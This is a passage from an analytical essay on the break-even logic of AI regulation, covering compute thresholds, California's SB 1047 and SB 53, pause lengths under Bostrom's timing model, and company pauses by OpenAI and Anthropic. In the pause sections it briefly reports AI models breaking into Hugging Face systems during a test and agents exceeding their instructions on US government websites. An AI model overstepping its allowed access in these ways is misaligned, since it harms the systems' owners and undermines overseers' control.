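
q* = K / (K + B)

Suppose compliance costs $5 million per model and averts a net $1 billion of harm when the model is dangerous. Then q* is 5 / 1,005, or about 0.5%. If they accept both figures and are consistent, supporters think at least 1 in 200 covered models is dangerous, and opponents think at most 1 in 200 is.

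B would be $1 billion if, for example, a dangerous model would do $10 billion of damage and the duties would prevent about a tenth of it. As before, the threshold can also be written as K / (r × L), where r is the risk reduction and L is the loss.

A share of 0.5% is easier to judge across a group of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) has a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Covering them all at $5 million each would cost $825 million, and the rule would break even if the expected number of dangerous models among them were about 0.8.

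### Reporting duties and licences

The kind of duty a compute threshold triggers affects this calculation more than where the threshold is set. The figures are illustrative, including the table's assumption that a dangerous model would do $10 billion of damage.

| Duty | Cost for a harmless model (K) | Share of the damage averted | Break-even share (q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to a regulator | $100,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
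| Test the model and reduce its risks | $5 million | 10% | 0.5% |
| Wait six months for a licence | $500 million | 50% | 10% |

The licence averts fifty times as much harm as the report but costs 5,000 times as much, mostly in benefits that users forgo while they wait. Its supporters therefore need to believe in a q a hundred times higher. (A cap that forbids training above a limit would need a higher q still if it also cost users every harmless model above the limit.)

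Someone can oppose a licence and still think that 1 in 20 frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) is dangerous. Opposing a reporting duty implies thinking either that fewer than 1 in 1,000 is dangerous or that reports do almost no good. If reports prevent only 0.01% of the damage, for example because nobody at the agency reads them, the reporting duty breaks even when 10% of frontier models are dangerous, as the licence does.

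*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the best-known defence of these rules, gives advice that fits the formula. It recommends that regulators attach inexpensive duties to crude measures such as computation, and costly duties to better measures such as tests of what a model can do. It also recommends higher thresholds for stricter duties. Crossing the compute threshold would lead to notification and testing, and the test results would determine which safeguards a developer needed. The EU's rules partly follow this pattern. If a developer can show that its model is harmless, K shrinks to little more than the cost of showing it.

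When a government moves a compute threshold, the relevant q is the probability that a model added or removed by the change is dangerous. If 2% of models above 10^26 FLOP are dangerous but only 0.1% of those between 10^25 and 10^26 are, a threshold of 10^25 could look worthwhile on average even if the burden of covering the smaller models outweighed the benefit.

K may also be higher for those smaller models. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, at 2024 prices. A $5 million compliance bill would add about 70% to the cost of the smaller run but only 7% to the cost of the larger one. Some developers might drop the model or keep it out of Europe, and K would then include whatever Europeans lost by not having it.

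### Whether computation predicts danger

A supporter of a particular compute threshold has to believe that some large models are dangerous, but also that computation predicts capability and that models below the threshold are rarely dangerous. The supporter also has to expect both of these last two claims to stay true for as long as the law remains unchanged.

There is good evidence that computation predicts general ability. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which larger training runs produced models that predicted text better. Computation also predicts average scores across many tests, though only weakly, and it is unreliable for any single task. That is a problem for a safety rule, because the danger often comes from one particular skill, such as breaking into computer networks.

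Heim and Koessler describe three links between training compute and risk. Compute predicts how well a model predicts text, which predicts what the model can do, which in turn predicts the risk. Each link is imperfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8, and compute were related to risk only through these links, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. The last link may be the weakest, since risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

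Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against thresholds in a 2024 essay. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted" because the relationship between computation and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She argued that smaller models often outperform larger ones, that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 had a clear scientific justification, and that the laws did not specify how to count computation. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers that draws on the essay, adds that thresholds could divert safety researchers from harms that are already happening. It recommends thresholds that change over time, other measures alongside them, and clearer rules for counting.

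Hooker and her critics disagreed less about computation than this suggests. Heim and Koessler also called computation a "very crude proxy for risk", and cited her essay in support. They differed over whether a crude measure is good enough, which depends on q*. Suppose developers have released 20,000 models, of which 10, or 0.05%, are dangerous. That is too few to justify a $5 million duty on every model. If a threshold catches 9 of the 10 along with 1,000 harmless models, 0.9% of the models above it are dangerous, which is enough to justify the duty even though about 99% are harmless. The same threshold would be far too crude for a licence that breaks even only when 10% of the models it covers are dangerous.

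There is little evidence on how well computation predicts risk rather than test scores. Few models have caused serious harm, and the data on computation are incomplete. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) notes that most well-known commercial developers did not disclose how much computation they used, so researchers relied on outside estimates, such as 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. An error of a factor of two is small compared with the tenfold gap between the American and European thresholds, but it can put a model near a threshold on the wrong side.

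### Dangerous models below the line

Developers can give a small model some of a large model's abilities by training it on the large model's outputs, which is called distillation. How much of the large model's computation counts toward the small model's total depends on the rules. The preamble to the AI Act says that generating artificial training data counts. Erben and colleagues would exclude the computation used to generate data that a developer could reuse for other models, partly because auditors can't easily tell which model produced the data. Under their method, a distilled model could have much of a frontier model's skill with a small fraction of its FLOP count.

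Small models can also do well on narrow tasks. Reaching 80% on a standard test of school mathematics once took a model with about 34 billion parameters. Specialised training raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, at about 2% of the original training cost. Erben and colleagues add that small models seem to lack the flexible reasoning of larger ones. This limitation is reassuring about models that could do many kinds of harm, but less so about a model trained for one harmful purpose.

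Biology is the clearest case. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth as much computation as general-purpose models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. None of the three laws in the table has an equivalent.

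Users can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each problem, for example by having it reason at length or choose the best of many attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below the threshold could then match models above it, which "threatens to break" the whole approach. The gains have limits, and a GPT-4-level model might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation without much more research. But on one well-known reasoning test, scores kept rising as computation grew 10,000-fold. A threshold could include this computation only by depending on how people use a model, which the developer may not know in advance. Erben and colleagues leave it out for a similar reason, since it happens after the developer has finished. This may be a fair way to divide responsibility, but it doesn't reduce the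 risk from the smaller model.

All this evidence counts against the belief that small models are rarely dangerous, but much less against covering large ones. If half of all dangerous models were below 10^26 FLOP, a threshold there would miss half of them, but covering each dangerous model above it would still be worth B. Someone who thinks small models are dangerous has a reason to want a lower threshold or an additional rule. They have a reason to oppose the threshold only if it makes people careless about models below it, which would be a side harm (S in the earlier notation).

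The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may then need further legislation. Legislators could therefore vote for the 10^26 threshold without believing that smaller models would remain safe.

### Whether the line stays in the right place

As training becomes more efficient, developers can reach a given ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But growing budgets and cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because they result in more and more models exceeding it, many of them far behind the frontier.

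Researchers counted 24 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. The median growth rates in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* imply about 77 by the end of 2026, and the forecast for 2028 is 165. The forecast for models above 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, is 81 at the end of 2028, so that threshold will probably cover many models too. These forecasts are very uncertain. Erben and colleagues' own projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 had ranges that ran from 25 models to 2,007.

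More models above the threshold can lower q. If the earlier example had 2,000 harmless models instead of 1,000, and still had 9 dangerous ones, the share of dangerous models would fall from 0.9% to 0.45%, just below the break-even share.

Crowding can also lower B, because regulators have less time for each model. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the unit can properly examine only 15 of 77 models, chooses them at random, and averts no harm from the rest, the average B falls from $1 billion to about $195 million, and q* rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. Someone could then want a higher threshold because the unit is small, even if their opinion of the models hasn't changed.

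This is partly why Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They wanted the threshold to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and thought the existing one would capture earlier models that probably posed no systemic risk.

A threshold that rises with the frontier, however, can exempt models as capable as those it was meant to catch, because the computation needed for a given ability falls over time. If it fell by two-thirds a year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP would take only 10^25 about two years later. Supporters of a rising threshold therefore need to believe either that the exempted models' abilities were never very dangerous or that society has learned to cope with them. Erben and colleagues suggest that society may learn to cope, for instance by using AI for defence. They also acknowledge that measuring efficiency gains at the frontier is prohibitively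 expensive, so nobody outside the companies knows how quickly models below a fixed threshold are becoming more capable.

Heim's advice shows how quickly the assumptions can change. In 2024, he and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training, the long first stage of training, because later stages usually used about 1% as much computation. They expected the link between computation and risk to weaken gradually, if at all. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that spent about 20% of its training computation on the later stages. The 2025 study for the Commission, which Heim wrote with three others, recommended counting all computation that directly updates the final model. The four wrote that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

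The EU has not updated its threshold to match its advisers' views. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, which is an argument about K. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that it made a review one of its priorities for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The 10^25 threshold therefore reflects what legislators believed in 2023 better than what policymakers in Brussels believe now.

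### The dispute over SB 1047

California has considered two bills by Senator Scott Wiener that set nearly the same compute threshold but impose very different duties. The legislature passed the first, SB 1047, in August 2024. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes its main threshold as more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, but a year later he signed SB 53, which also uses 10^26 FLOP.

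SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 would have required them to be able to shut their models down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. In SB 53, Wiener moved away from direct rules about how companies operate and relied on transparency and reporting, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains.

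A person can support one bill and oppose the other without changing their value of q. Suppose two legislators both think that 1% of the covered models are dangerous and that SB 1047 would avert a net $1 billion of harm for each dangerous one. One expects a compliance cost (K) of $5 million per model, so the bill breaks even at a q of 0.5% and she votes for it. The other votes against it because he expects K to be $50 million, which raises the break-even point to 4.8%. At a q of 1%, the vote changes when K passes about $10 million. Auditors and developers could supply evidence about K.

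Much of the opposition to SB 1047 was about K. Critics feared that no company could publish a model openly if it had to be able to shut down every copy, and K would then include everything that other people might have built with open models. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous and could give the public a false sense of security. These objections concern S and the models below the threshold, and neither requires a low q for the large models. Some opponents did also disagree about q, because they thought catastrophic harm from AI was far-fetched.

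New York had a similar dispute. Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She was objecting to the cost and vagueness of the duties. The amendment also defined large developers by revenue instead of computation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A revenue test reserves the heavier duties for companies that can afford them, though it doesn't make a model safer. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $5 million compliance bill would be 1% of that revenue.

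Newsom signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 1047. This gives a range for q, the share of dangerous models, if SB 53 breaks even at 0.1%, the figure for the reporting duty, and SB 1047 at 4.8%, the figure for the more pessimistic legislator. A consistent governor who accepted those figures would put q between them. Many people who wanted SB 1047 to become law could have given an estimate in the same range.

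## A pause of limited length

A pause stops a company, or a whole industry, from building anything more advanced for a time, whereas a licence that takes six months to obtain delays one model. The main drawback of a pause is that people get the technology's benefits later. If the technology would save lives, much of the harm from this delay consists of deaths. These can be compared directly with the deaths the pause might prevent, without putting a monetary value on a life.

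### Deaths during a delay

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose, crudely, that superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived, unless it killed everyone. A one-year delay would then result in 60 million preventable deaths, and it would save as many lives in expectation if it cut the chance of everyone dying by 0.75 percentage points. For a six-week delay, the figures are about 7 million deaths and 0.09 points.

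These figures are values of p × r. If a year of extra safety work removes a tenth of the risk, a consistent supporter of the delay has to put the baseline risk at 7.5% or more. If it removes half, they only have to put it at 1.5% or more.

The table shows how much the figure changes under other illustrative assumptions. Each entry is the reduction in the chance of everyone dying, in percentage points, at which the delay would do as much good as harm.

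| Assumption | One-year delay | Six-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence would prevent every death | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Even after the delay, it has a 50% chance of killing everyone | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| It would prevent only one death in ten | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| It would prevent no deaths but double the world's income | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Life-years count instead of lives | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| For each living person, 99 future people also count | 0.008 | 0.0009 |

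The second row is lower because someone who dies during the delay loses only a chance of rescue. If the launch would have killed everyone, that person lost nothing from the delay, so a pessimist about the launch should also think delay is less harmful. The income row compares a year's world output, about $120 trillion, with eight billion lives valued at $10 million each.

The life-years row assumes that superintelligence would cure diseases without slowing ageing. A typical person who dies during the year would then lose perhaps 15 years of life, while the average person would lose about 40 in an extinction. If superintelligence stopped ageing, old and young people would have about the same number of years to gain, and counting life-years would give roughly the same answer as counting lives.

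Counting future people lowers the reduction in AI risk needed to justify a one-year delay, because extinction would prevent all of their lives, whereas the delay would hardly affect them. But the required reduction can't fall to zero, however many future people are counted. If nuclear war or an engineered pandemic has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity in any given year, and superintelligence would remove this danger, a one-year delay has to cut the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points to make humanity safer.

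### Bostrom's go/no-go model

The most detailed calculation of this kind is in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom (2026), a philosopher known for his warnings about extinction. Bostrom asks what launch date would be best for people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, and he rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

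His simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth of 73 years minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a remaining life of around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching gives the longer life expectancy when

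(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%.

That result depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the cut-off would fall to 33%. The cut-off also can't be used to choose between launching now and launching in five years, because the model leaves out the option of waiting. Someone who accepts every input should still refuse a 97% risk, or even a 20% risk, if a short delay would lower it enough. Bostrom devotes most of the paper to the question of when to launch, and he warns that his analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations".

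### How long to wait

In the timing model, the risk at launch falls by a constant percentage each year as safety research advances, while people continue to die of other causes. Let k be the share of the remaining AI risk that another year of research removes, and h the share of people who die in that year. Another year's wait is worthwhile, roughly, as long as

k × p > h × (1 − p)

The left side is the fall in AI risk. The right side is the chance of dying during the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch would have succeeded. Working out Bostrom's model with the inputs above gives these waiting times:

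| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 25% | Launch now | 2.8 years | 2.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress favours a fairly early one because most of the risk soon disappears. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. In an extreme case, where the risk is very high and research hardly reduces it, the best choice in his model is never to launch.

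So we can infer little about p from a person's preferred delay unless we also know k. Someone who wants to launch today might put the risk at 5%, or might put it at 50% and think that safety research is nearly useless.

The model also treats death as equally likely in every year, which shortens the recommended waits considerably. With an average of 40 years remaining, 2.5% of people, or 200 million, would die each year, more than three times the real number. Most people are far from old age, so far fewer would die during a short delay than the model implies. In the case where the risk starts at 25% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait with real death rates is about eleven years instead of 2.8, even if deaths among people now alive have risen to 1% a year by then.

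### Discounting, quality of life and diminishing returns

Bostrom next assumes that people care less about the distant future, using a discount rate of 3% a year. Nearly all of the benefit of superintelligence lies centuries ahead, while the risk of dying at launch is immediate, so discounting favours a later launch. At 3%, a remaining life of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of life today, and a remaining life of 40 years is worth about 18. The cut-off in the go/no-go model therefore falls from 97% to 44%.

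A better life after launch has the opposite effect. If life would be twice as good, the 44% rises to 72%. The effect is limited because even an infinitely good future is worth nothing to someone the launch kills. If the expected improvement is large enough, discounting even favours an earlier launch, since an impatient person wants the better life to begin soon.

Diminishing returns to extra years of life make people more cautious again. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. He represents this with a standard formula in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before, and he bases the rate of decline on studies in health economics. On its own, this adjustment lowers the 97% cut-off only to about 93%. The formula implies that a person would accept a 50% risk of immediate death for a life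 about two and a half times as long, which many people would surely refuse.

Individuals also have different interests. A healthy 20-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting a year, while someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year may lose nearly everything the technology could offer. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, and that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore shortens the best delay. (He acknowledges that an old person may prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild.)

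### A pause late in development

For many of the inputs he tries, Bostrom favours developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before putting it into general use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He favours this because he expects safety research to go much faster once the system exists. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Afterwards, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then several slower years, after which only fundamental research is left.

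Suppose the risk is 10% on the day the system is ready, and two months of testing would remove a third of it. The testing would lower the risk by 3.3 percentage points, while by the crude sum a two-month wait breaks even at about 0.13 points. Some years later, the remaining risk might be 3%, and another year of research might remove only a fiftieth of it. That would lower the risk by 0.06 points, but a year's delay needs a reduction of 0.75 points to break even. If progress slows in this way, the best pause is long enough to get the early reductions in risk and ends soon after.

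If the early gains are large, the best pause in Bostrom's model usually lasts months or a few years. In several scenarios, the best strategy also includes speeding up development beforehand to reach the pause sooner. The best pause is shorter if the world becomes more dangerous as the system nears completion, for example because weaker AI helps people make biological weapons. It is longer if doctors learn to slow ageing without superintelligence, since fewer people would then die waiting.

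Bostrom also models a developer that doesn't know how dangerous its system is. The true risk might be anything from 1% to 99%, and the developer repeats a crude test as its safety work advances. A system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time, so a single result is weak evidence, and the developer learns much more from a series of failures. In this model, the best pause has no fixed length. The developer launches soon if the system keeps passing, typically within a year or two, and continues its safety work if the system fails. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to hold off launching after a bad result.

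Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm, which belong under S in the formula. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that matters more. Work may move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances abruptly when it ends. The pause may also become permanent. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, although their probabilities could determine whether many policies are worth adopting.

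### Future people, preferences and consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent. He objects most to Bostrom's counting only people alive today, which surprised him because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism. Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves the alternative for future work. Häggström replies that this lets Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion as merely the output of a calculation, and that researchers are responsible for which question they choose to answer first.

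The best length for a pause depends on whom we count. In the case where the risk starts at 25% and falls by 10% a year, suppose that the people of the far future outweigh everyone alive, and that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. The best wait is then about 31 years, compared with eleven when only living people count and they die at real rates. Bostrom would probably not dispute this, since he cites his own 2003 finding that very long delays can be best if future people count and the delays make extinction less likely.

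Häggström's next objection is that Bostrom's model misdescribes what living people want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom rejects a similar view, that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. He suggests that people who hold it confuse a long life with the illness and loneliness that now come with old age. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

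That study shows that old people value the life they have, but not that they would gamble it, and their reluctance to trade away even a few weeks might suggest the opposite. If Häggström is right, most people value the benefit of superintelligence much less than 1,400 years would suggest, and delay does correspondingly less harm. Nobody can settle this by theory, but a careful survey could provide some evidence.

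Häggström's remaining objection is about consent, which the formula does not include. He thinks that nobody should take such a risk without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions this. Someone with this view may oppose a launch at a risk of 0.1% but support it after a worldwide vote in favor. We could therefore infer very little about p from that person's position on a pause.

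People also disagree about how quickly safety research can work. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. He doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligence safe. Bostrom's short pauses depend on safety research progressing rapidly once the system exists. Someone who counts only living people and supports a ten-year delay has to think it would cut the risk by about 7.5 percentage points. On those terms, a person who puts the total risk at 5% can't consistently support the delay, but one who puts it at 30% easily could.

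### From the 2023 letter to OpenAI's pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company did. By the crude sum, a six-month delay to superintelligence needs to remove about 0.4 points of risk to be worthwhile. But GPT-4 was far from superintelligence, so researchers would have spent the six months studying systems unlike the ones that now worry them. On Bostrom's assumptions, that is the least productive time to pause. The letter's supporters could answer that the pause would have given governments time to write rules, a benefit that didn't depend on the systems of 2023 closely resembling later ones.

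Each pause in 2026 was a single company's decision about its own models. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, during an internal test of the models' hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, also described early evidence that a coming model might reach the company's highest category of hacking ability. OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, for two weeks. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that the largest planned run remained on hold while smaller runs and tests continued.

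OpenAI paused training again in September while it reviewed cases in which its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses.

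If this pause delayed superintelligence by a week, then by the crude sum, it would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.01 percentage points to be worthwhile. But extinction wasn't the only danger OpenAI had in mind, or even the most obvious one. A company can justify a short pause by the damage an escaped agent might do the following month. If the pause cost OpenAI $300 million and the new safeguards were meant to prevent a $10 billion disaster, OpenAI would break even if they lowered the chance of that disaster by 3 percentage points. After several incidents in one summer, an executive could believe the safeguards would achieve this, even while thinking extinction impossible.

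The pause also resembled Bostrom's plan with repeated tests, since its end depended on safeguards rather than a date, but OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns by individual companies were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify. He also thought companies had not yet used the extra time for serious preventive controls. If he is right, r for these pauses may have been close to zero.

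### Anthropic's six weeks

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing AI development without stopping it. He expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He accepts that delay will lead to deaths, but wants it anyway so that work on safety can keep up. Gould and Bostock quote his claim that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If "greatly" means by half, a delay of that length breaks even at a baseline risk of 1.5% to 3%.

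At the end of November he announced a much shorter delay. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment (how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from developing more powerful models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

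If the six-week pause delayed superintelligence by the full six weeks, it would need to cut the risk by 0.09 percentage points to break even. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later. He thinks the true delay is slightly longer. By the model's figure, about 400,000 people would die during the delay, and the pause would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 20,000.

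### Why six weeks can become three days

A pause affects risk only if it changes when AI reaches some level of capability. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* accordingly defines "pacing" by the date at which developers build AI above a given level. The date at which one company starts a training run is only loosely related to that date.

Pretraining is only one step in developing a model. A company that pauses it can still improve its algorithms, run smaller experiments and further train its existing models. Some of this work makes the postponed run more efficient, which recovers part of the lost time. Other companies also continue their own work during the pause. The pause therefore delays capabilities by less than its own length.

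A rule that applies to every new model can have a much larger effect. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Each model helps to build the next, so the delays accumulate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model to calculate how much such rules would delay superintelligence. The last two columns below apply the crude sum to the modelled delays.

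| Measure | Modelled delay | Deaths in that time | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | 330,000 to 490,000 | 0.004 to 0.006 points |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | 37 days | 6 million | 0.08 points |
| 60-day wait for every new frontier model | 126 days | 21 million | 0.26 points |

A two-week rule thus delays capabilities more than ten times as much as a six-week postponement. All three estimates come from versions of one group's model, so their agreement on the general pattern isn't independent confirmation of it. The estimates are also very uncertain, as Lifland says of his own results for waiting periods.

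Gould and Bostock nevertheless think these delays are small, because research can continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait so short that he is almost speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the edge of a canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 km/h when he ought to stop. He now thinks 85 km/h would have been fairer than 50 km/h.

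A pause that delays capabilities only briefly has a small effect, but it also sacrifices little. Almost anyone who takes the risk seriously should accept a loss of 0.005 points in exchange for six weeks of extra work on security and alignment, so we can infer hardly anything about p from someone's support for Anthropic's delay. The extra work may also matter more than the delay. In Gan's model of a laboratory's computing power, introduced in the section on public spending, moving computing power from customers to safety research without delaying any new capability came within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cut capability research. Nearly all of the safety benefit in that model therefore comes from the additional research rather than the delay. Someone who believes this should want Anthropic to keep its 100 employees on safety work after January, and should care much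 less about the start date.

### What a lead allows

The length of a useful pause also depends on how far ahead a developer is. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead, its system would have a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if launched today, and three more months of work would lower this to 8%. The company should wait, because waiting lowers the risk by 2 percentage points and the delay loses about 0.2. But suppose it waits six months, and a less careful competitor launches after three with a 20% risk of catastrophe. That is twice the risk of the leader launching today, and the last three months of the pause delay only the leader.

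This result could change if the second company is just as careful, because losing the race would then harm no one else, although the leader's safety work would be wasted unless it had shared it. It could also change if every leading company pauses together, because none of them would use up its lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would be better off if all slowed down but has a reason not to do so alone. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support international work on the tools that a joint slowdown would need. According to Fudan University's summary, Anthropic had similarly argued in a June report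 that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint, verifiable pause by laboratories in several countries.

Estimates of the lead therefore matter a great deal. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes the passage in which Amodei announces the delay and calls six weeks very substantial. He says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A lead of that size is enough for Bostrom's shorter pauses but not for the many years that Lifland wants, which is why Lifland thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That reason is a claim about S, and he could give it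 even if he put p quite high.

A developer can also lose its lead through theft. If a rival copies the weights of a finished model, a six-month lead may disappear in a day. Time spent on security, one of Anthropic's two reasons for its delay, can therefore preserve more of the lead than it uses, which leaves room for a later pause. The case for saving the lead for that later pause depends on how close superintelligence is. Bostrom would use it when the system is ready to study, while Amodei believes the most dangerous period has already begun.

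Condon reports that President Trump told journalists in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there. But the further ahead a country is, the longer it can pause before anyone overtakes it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions. To be consistent, someone who believes the lead is large needs another reason to oppose a short pause, such as a low p or doubt that the time would make AI safer. Trump seems to have one, since Condon also reports that he thinks fears about AI are overblown.

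## A prohibition on superintelligence

Unlike a pause, an open-ended ban ends only when someone shows that the technology is safe enough to build. Every supporter of such a ban therefore has an acceptable risk, meaning the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would allow development.

Someone who supports a ban today must, if they are consistent, think the baseline risk (p) is above the highest risk they would accept. A supporter who puts p at 2% has to set that limit below 2%, while one who puts p at 95% could set it anywhere below 95%. Support for a ban therefore reveals more about how much proof someone would demand when that person is fairly optimistic about superintelligence than when they are very alarmed.

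### The risk without a ban

The best-known call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. It asks for a prohibition until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for going ahead. More than 71,000 people have signed it, including five Nobel laureates, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The statement gives no probability. Its preface mentions economic obsolescence and lost freedoms as well as extinction, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still sign it.

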